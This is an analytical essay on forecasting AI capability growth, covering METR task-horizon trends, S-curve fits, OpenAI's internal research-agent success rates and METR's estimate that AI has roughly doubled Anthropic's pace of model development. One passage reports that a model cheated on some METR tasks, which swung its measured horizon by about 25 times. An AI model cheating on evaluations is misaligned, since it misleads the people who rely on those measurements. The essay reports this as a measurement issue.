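The 80% task horizon might already show such a slowdown. It rose from 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 66 for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% chart showed stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise until o3, and then a return to the old slope. Todd thought Opus 4.6 was on the recent trend or slightly below it. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about five months, between the old pace and the new one. But METR's interval for Opus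 4.6 runs from 27 to 170 minutes, which is too wide to tell which reading is right.

The 50% horizon more than doubled between the same two Claude models in less than three months. Both figures come from the same test, so a forecaster could find either a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration in early 2026, depending on which success rate they chose.

The broader evidence doesn't show a slowdown yet. Wiblin found in July 2026 that the ECI was still rising at its faster post-2024 rate. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, then returned to the rate of the previous two years.

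Some evidence also suggests that the gains come from more than written-out reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's newest flagship model in September 2026 without letting it write down intermediate steps. Its 50% task horizon under these conditions was probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks from METR's. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had forecast that such horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

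Astra solved nearly everything in the test, so the estimate is rough, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour. Reinforcement learning may also improve a model's quick answers, in which case the result doesn't separate the effect of that training from that of larger models. Still, a model that depended mainly on written reasoning should have done much worse.

### Would a levelling-off be visible in advance?

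Things that grow exponentially for a while often follow an S-curve. An S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential, reaches its steepest point (the inflection point) halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens. The S-curve in this invented example has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

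The exponential and the S-curve do not differ by a factor of two until year 10, after the S-curve has passed its inflection point. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a levelling-off could be well under way before it was clear in METR's task-horizon measurements.

METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. If all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can greatly change the estimate of where progress levels off. Any such estimate is therefore unreliable, but that isn't evidence that progress will never level off.

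*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR's original paper had tried the same kind of curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

The two groups disagree at least partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits its trends to logarithms, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so an estimate 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts over 3,000 times as much as one ten times too high for GPT-2. Their best fit therefore depends mainly on the last few models and very little on the first few years.

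Newer models have already exceeded that curve's ceiling. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours. If the inflection point came then, at half the ceiling, the ceiling would be three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and even the lower bound of its interval is above five. METR's change of tasks makes the comparison inexact, but a single S-curve with its inflection point in mid-2025 now looks very unlikely.

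Ge and colleagues also proposed a version with two S-curves, one for the underlying model and another for reasoning. They multiply the two because reasoning adds more to a stronger model. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the underlying model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, improvement in the underlying models was slowing when reasoning took over, and the two together looked like uninterrupted exponential growth.

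This is also the usual reply to the S-curve objection. Each method may level off, but total progress can continue if a new method takes over first. Ge and colleagues accept this argument and say that continued exponential growth is plausible, but they object to taking the next method for granted. A chart of past models can't show whether another method as useful as reasoning will turn up.

They also proved a theorem about what stacked S-curves look like. If *k* methods multiply together and their inflection points are evenly spaced a time *α* apart, then between the first and last of these points capability at time *x* roughly follows:

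exp(−(*α*/2) × (*k* − *x*/*α*)²)

The growth rate of this expression is *k* − *x*/*α*, which falls steadily until it reaches zero. With three methods, for instance, all three contribute at first, then two, then one, then none. Progress from a fixed set of methods can therefore look roughly exponential for a while, but its growth rate must gradually fall. The task horizon's growth rate has risen since 2024. A new method that arrives late and improves quickly could cause that rise, and the fitted version allows for it because reasoning has its own, steeper curve. But developers need a continuing supply of new methods to keep growth exponential, and bigger or more frequent ones to speed it up.

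The two-curve model's projection matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's tasks became too easy two months before that, so there are no data yet to decide between the two projections. Astra's performance without written reasoning does count against the idea that the underlying models had stopped improving much by late 2024. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has more adjustable numbers than METR's and that they judged it on the same data they fitted it to.

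### Could growth be faster than exponential?

Todd reports that many people expect the task horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. An AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish tasks lasting weeks should need few new skills for tasks lasting months. If so, each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the one before.

One of Todd's readers had recently come to doubt this because it doesn't describe people very well. A junior programmer who learns to deliver a large feature in a few weeks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior programmer at guiding a project with a million lines of code. Longer tasks may need different skills as well as more of the same ones.

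Nguyen and Fithian's results leave both possibilities open, and nobody has measured tasks long enough to find out which is right. If tasks lasting weeks are about as hard for AI as tasks lasting months, just as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, the horizon could rise sharply with only a modest gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply with task length, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving.

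Revenue seems like a more solid measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined revenue can look as if it is growing faster than exponentially even when no company's growth rate has risen, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

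For the task horizon itself, Moss tested four shapes of growth on METR's data and found that they fitted about equally well. One was a plain exponential, two could grow faster than that, and one levelled off. They give very different dates for when AI would complete very long tasks half the time:

| Shape of growth | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
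| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law could have grown faster or slower than an exponential, and the faster version fit the data better. Moss used only METR's newer data, which start with GPT-4. A METR researcher replied that a plain exponential or a slightly faster power law would probably fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss then added the older models and still found little difference in how well the curves fit, although none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace in 2024 well.

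Moss's dates for when AI could do a month of work differ by only ten months across the three curves that keep growing, which is less than the uncertainty about each date. Even for 125 years of work, the dates differ by less than three years. So over the next five to ten years, whether growth continues matters much more than whether it is exponential or somewhat faster.

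## Do the measured trends hold for real work?

Moss's dates are for tasks like METR's, and a month of work in a test suite differs from a month in an office. Until September 2026, people outside the AI companies had little data to compare the two. OpenAI has since published how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. The length of task that agents can complete half the time seems to have grown nearly as fast at OpenAI as in METR's tests. But the tasks at OpenAI are much shorter, and performance at high reliability may be improving far more slowly.

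### How METR builds a task horizon

A task horizon comes from a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people need for a task. METR runs each agent about eight times on each task, according to *METR Time Horizons*, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve using the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% task horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.6. The same curve can then be read at other success rates:

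| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 98% | about 1 minute |

METR published the first two values, and the other two are calculated from them. The calculated values are rough because a curve fitted to all the tasks may be wrong at its ends, but they illustrate why METR warns against handing over every task shorter than the horizon.

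The curve can also fit badly in the middle. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post objects to drawing conclusions about AGI dates or US-China competition from just 14 samples.

### Where the measurement stops working

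Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to write and time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 took people 16 hours or longer, so solving one more raises a model's success rate on these tasks by 20 percentage points. Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR also often has to guess how long these tasks take people. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) quotes a METR researcher describing the measurement behind the Opus 4.6 result as "extremely noisy."

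How cheating is scored makes an even larger difference. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

Some flaws can make the models look worse than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer and harder. If a skilled programmer would fail most month-long projects of some kind, an AI could match the programmer on those projects and still have a 50% horizon of under a month. It would be fairer to compare the AI's success rate with people's success rate on the same tasks.

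### METR's new tasks

METR replaced this suite in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its new report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The trend continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. An increase from 12-hour tasks for Opus 4.6 in February to 40-hour tasks in September would mean a doubling every four months, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

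Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast slower progress. In January, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers presumably reject plenty of people's evaluation ideas too, so the first result would be more informative if we knew how often they judge human designs useful.

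### OpenAI's own research tasks

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents had become more successful between January and July at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

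The November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for work the agents did on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September OpenAI had also announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works "under human direction", which explains how it can do such tasks when OpenAI's agents fail on about two-thirds of tasks lasting less than a day. A system that people keep correcting can finish a job of several days even if it would rarely do so unaided. The announcement and the table are both accurate, but only the table's results are comparable with a METR horizon.

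Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Narrower categories vary even more:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
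| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The last two answers to "can AI do AI research?" are much less encouraging than the first two, though all of them come from the same company in the same year. Task length may explain some of the difference, since answering a question is usually quicker than writing serving code. But AI is supposed to be best at writing code. Code for a large, unusual internal system may require knowledge that no public benchmark tests.

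OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and an AI system graded the work. Because the company had reasons to want good numbers, a success rate of only 25% on its own serving code is more believable.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data like these show the famous charts to be "badly misleading". He calculates that AI agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He reads the equivalent figure as about nine minutes in a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

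For comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real ones. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks or the scenario would predict, so the gap is widening.

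His comparison is useful because these forecasts should work best at an AI company. The workers are experts in using AI, the work is mostly digital, and agents can work on the code without a regulator's approval. If agents can't reliably do half an hour of work there, they are unlikely to reliably do nine hours at an insurance company.

Still, part of the 33-fold gap comes from comparing different kinds of human time. METR's times are for people who have general skill in the field but are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's classifier estimated times for the everyday tasks of OpenAI's researchers, so its times are probably closer to a specialist's. One hour in OpenAI's estimates could therefore equal several hours on METR's scale.

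| How much faster specialists are | Gap that remains at OpenAI | Equivalent delay, if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 33-fold | 20 months |
| 3 times | 11-fold | 14 months |
| 10 times | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

Even the largest gap in the table is less than two years of progress at the recent pace. A delay of that length matters much more to someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 than to someone who expects it in 2035. But the delay stays that short only if performance on real work is improving as fast as benchmark performance, which Naam disputes.

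Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates. The longest value on his chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The nine-hour horizon at 80% success comes from extending the relationship between the two measures to newer models, and METR didn't measure it on the suite that Naam uses.

### What impossible tasks do to an 80% horizon

Researchers sometimes give an agent a task that is ambiguous, or impossible with the tools it has. A test designer would remove such a task, but in an office, not completing it counts as a failure. Even a few such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

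To see why, take the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 and suppose that some fraction of tasks, at every length, can't be completed by anyone:

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| 10% | 8.2 hours | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 5.1 hours | None |

The model is equally capable in every row. When 15% of the tasks are impossible, its 50% horizon falls by less than half, but its 80% horizon falls by 90%. When 20% are impossible, the model can't reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

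Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He may be right, but an 80% horizon is so sensitive to these failures that a small error in the adjustment could change it severalfold. An employer would also care about some of these failures, because part of an employee's job is to notice when a request makes no sense and ask what the boss wants.

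### Is the gap in the level or in the growth?

OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check of the growth rate. Suppose that 2–4 hours and 4–8 hours stand for about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. A METR-style curve through the two success rates for each month then gives:

| Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
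| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the real tasks show growth almost as fast as METR's. At 80%, they show hardly any growth, as Naam says. Both descriptions of the same seven months are correct, so people can't settle whether the trend holds without specifying a success rate.

The 50% row is much more trustworthy than the 80% row. OpenAI's October success rate on 2–4 hour tasks was already 46%, so the 50% horizon is close to the data. The 80% row depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the doubling time at 80% would fall from 19 months to under eight, while the doubling time at 50% would barely change. The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because he adjusted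 his figure and this one is unadjusted. He also had more detailed data, so his finding of slow growth at 80% is more credible than if it rested on this calculation alone. Still, June to October is a short time, and Google's chart covers only one period, so it provides no growth rate.

iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology report, says OpenAI warned that staff may also have delegated different work as the models improved. An agent's success rate will rise more slowly than its ability if researchers give it harder jobs as they gain confidence in it, and faster if they learn to avoid the jobs it fails at. The first seems more likely, given how much more work researchers now give to agents, but OpenAI could find out by rerunning a fixed sample of old requests on each new model.

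AI probably performs much worse on real work than on the benchmarks, but at 50% success it is probably improving at a similar rate on both. If METR's working week is also a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and differences between specialist and generalist time could account for more than half of that gap, measured in doublings. The main disagreement is about reliability. Agents that succeed half the time are useful when somebody can easily check the result and try again. Replacing the person who checks requires reliability much closer to that in the bottom row, where the evidence for rapid growth is weakest.

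### Progress is easiest to see where answers are easy to check

Developers concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Benchmarks use the same kind of task because it is cheap to score, so they mainly cover the areas where progress should be fastest.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found that the most striking gains in the first year of reasoning models came in areas with easily verified answers. This pattern may also affect METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement.

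Benchmark tasks can leave out the work of deciding what a program should do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes a METR task in which the programmer has to match payments across time zones and currencies. It took human experts almost 24 hours on average, and it came with a 3,000-word specification. Somebody had already decided what the program should do in every awkward case, which in many jobs is most of the difficulty.

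*Against the METR graph*, by the writer Nathan Witkin, lists several differences between METR's original tasks and real work that METR itself has acknowledged. The tasks were all scored automatically, and none involved other agents who might cooperate or compete. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few carried a heavy penalty for mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. OpenAI's researchers work on messy problems with other people, and their agents' success rate on 2–4 hour tasks doubled in seven months. A benchmark unrelated to real work would be unlikely to rise alongside that success rate.

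But OpenAI's September data have a milder form of the same problem, because the company included only tasks whose outcome it could establish. If agents do worse on tasks whose outcome is hard to judge, the true success rate is lower than the published one.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Benchmarks often give credit for partly finished work. For example, OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra with a partial-credit score on a professional-work test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Such scores can overstate how useful a model is at work, because if 80% of a report is correct and the rest is invented, someone else has to fix it.

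The same article gives a stricter figure from OpenAI. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and a user who asks only once can't tell whether their question is one of these.

None of these tests shows how fast AI is improving at work that is hard to check. METR's new judgement tasks and Epoch AI's employee standard are too recent to have a trend, and AI that isn't good enough yet could be improving at any rate. Programming agents, for example, failed most useful tasks a few years before they succeeded at them.

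### The "normal technology" view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument for slow change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing a method, developing useful products, and adopting those products across the economy. They argue that even if invention is fast, adoption takes decades, because people have to reorganise their work, firms have to replace their systems, and society has to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

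Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole building around many small motors, a change that took about 40 years. A law firm that gives each lawyer a chatbot may similarly gain little until it reorganizes its work, however good the chatbot is.

This argument would hold even if AI did every task well, but the reliability figures strengthen it, because organisations will be slow to hand over work to a system that fails unpredictably, particularly where failures are dangerous. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

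OpenAI provides some of the strongest evidence in the other direction. At the start of 2026, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median had risen to over $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October to $2,400. The agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays, according to iXBT. People can reorganise their work within months when a tool is useful and nobody stops them.

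OpenAI's researchers are very unusual workers, though. They built the tool, they don't pay list prices for it, and their mistakes rarely injure anyone. Their heavy use of it also doesn't prove that they get more research done. Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in one quarter is broader evidence of fast adoption, since most of its customers have to pay and can leave. But much of that money comes from software and office work, where adoption is easiest, so it doesn't show that adoption is fast in hospitals, courts or construction.

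The "normal technology" view is therefore strongest on AI's economic effects and weakest on AI research. A forecast that most office work will be automated by 2032 can come true only if thousands of organisations change, while a forecast of an automated coder requires change at only one AI company, which is eager to make it.

### Do current methods lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, makes a more fundamental objection. He has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. He says they lack a good internal model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan by imagining the results of their actions. A child learns how objects fall and break from a few years of watching and touching them.

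One of LeCun's arguments uses the model described earlier, in which every step has the same small chance of a fatal mistake. If each word is a step and the chance is one in a thousand, a language model would complete a 1,000-word answer 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer less than once in 20,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are unrealistic. A model can recover from a mistake by running its code, seeing the error and fixing it. Developers can also make mistakes rarer, which lets the model complete longer tasks. Agents can complete jobs that last a working week and involve producing enormous amounts of text, which is strong evidence that mistakes are not the barrier LeCun expected. This doesn't refute his point about the physical world, since METR's tasks take place almost entirely on computers.

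Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable outside situations resembling their training data. He also objects to METR's central idea of measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A task can be quick for a person and hard for a machine, or the reverse, so a single number can hide absurd failures. When METR's chart came out in 2025, he ridiculed a popular prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks lasting over an hour. He seems to have been right, since in March 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at only 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

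The sceptics' position looks weakest in mathematics. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the result holds up, repetition of the training data can't explain it, because no earlier proof existed. It would still be unclear how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge.

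A checked proof is strong evidence that these systems can reason their way to something new, but it is little evidence that they have judgement, because a proof is the clearest example of work with a verifiable answer. Zvi, who takes fast progress very seriously, describes the same mix of strong reasoning and weak judgement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback he has seen is negative.

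According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models and think people are better than AI at choosing what to research. But some who work on pre-training said they had developed ideas with an AI agent, and one said it had made important suggestions. Another specialist thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

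## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Forecasts based on spending assume that AI companies have to buy most of their progress. If AI does more of the research itself, progress depends less on new money and those forecasts fail. In the earlier example, a milestone that needs 10,000 times today's effective compute arrives in 3.4 years if spending on training keeps growing, and in 6.4 years if it stays flat. If AI made algorithmic progress three and a half times as fast, measured in doublings, and sustained that pace, the milestone would arrive in about 1.7 years with growing spending and 2.2 years with flat spending. A freeze in spending would then delay it by six months instead of three years.

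At the growth rates in that example, overall progress would double in pace if algorithms improved three and a half times as fast. METR thinks the overall pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mainly because of AI.

### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work at the company. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient the training methods had become, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

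The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

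METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues used the 1.7 figure when they revised their forecasts.

People still run the research. Employees told METR that AI helps mostly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes one researcher who said that promising directions turn up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Researchers also reported early signs of more independent work in several parts of the training process.

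The same article points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. This timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration than it looks, because METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. On that view, AI explains the start of the acceleration least well.

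### How solid is the factor of two?

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

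METR has some claim to be trusted on this, because it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, and it had thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's disclosure that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future. The factor of two is the view of most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project.

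The published scores are also consistent with a much smaller acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the old rate of progress look too slow and the new one too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with rivals is the misleading one.

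The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by a different argument. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and large runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Treating that jump separately leaves the rest of the line only 1.4 times as steep as before.

Ord's reading fits the released models fairly well, since progress seemed to return to its old rate after Mythos. But METR also had scores for three internal models whose training finished between July and October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single jump followed by ordinary progress no longer fits. The researcher Buck Shlegeris instead replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main evidence that Anthropic let it publish. That may well be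 true, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried a partial check of METR's result using public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced. This is the most reassuring of the replies because other people can repeat his check.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, a period that began six months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that those models had already sped up progress, and it did not attribute the speedup to AI doing research. METR's baseline therefore averages a slower period with a faster one. Comparing the past year only with the reasoning-model era might show a smaller acceleration.

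All of this concerns one company and tasks that are easy to grade. METR says its estimate could be too high because the index focuses on checkable tasks, because causes other than AI may have contributed, or because Anthropic started unusually slowly. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently and the index has sometimes moved less than the models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, AI's benchmark scores haven't accelerated much, but AI has begun to help solve famous open problems.

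Some acceleration is likely, and a doubling is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic. How much of the acceleration AI caused is much less certain.

### Training compute still drives progress

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could rule out the growth of computing power as the reason for the acceleration. Readers could wrongly conclude from this wording that computing power had stopped mattering.

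METR's claim is about a change in the growth rate. Training compute kept growing and improving the models, but it didn't grow faster than before. The rates from the worked example, which show the difference, are industry estimates, not Anthropic's own figures. The right-hand column assumes that overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate.

| Doublings of effective compute per year | Before | After |
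|---|---|---|
| From training compute | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| From algorithmic progress | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Total | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Compute contributes nothing to the increase from 3.9 to 7.8 doublings a year, but it still provides 30% of the new total, down from almost 60% of the old one. If training compute stopped growing, progress would immediately fall from 7.8 doublings a year to 5.5, and it would fall further if the new methods worked only in larger models.

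Companies also buy things other than training compute. Anthropic's spending on compute for all research, including experiments and its staff's own use of Claude, rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

This may explain why METR appears to disagree with the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. According to Naam, they attribute much of the speed-up to spending and other inputs, while METR attributes most of it to AI. METR looked at what had changed at a single company, and ruled out only one kind of spending as the cause. Anyone who counts all the inputs will attribute more of the speed-up to spending, because budgets for experiments, staff, data and AI agents have all been growing.

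The two explanations also overlap, because AI agents run on chips that cost money. When the median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, this can accurately be described as AI speeding up research or as a large new research expense. The second description is more useful for forecasting what happens if investment dries up, since a company that can't pay for the chips loses the agents too.

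### From a tenfold speed-up to a twofold one

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

These numbers come from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and from interviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess risk and concluded that it provided little evidence. The sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and METR's previous research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. One likely problem is that AI lets people do work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Ten extra charts that a researcher produces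 in an afternoon would have taken days without AI, but if only one was worth having, research hasn't become ten times as fast.

Output measures have a similar flaw. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

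Still, a very large speed-up for researchers is consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubling and works out what it implies about researchers' speed-up.

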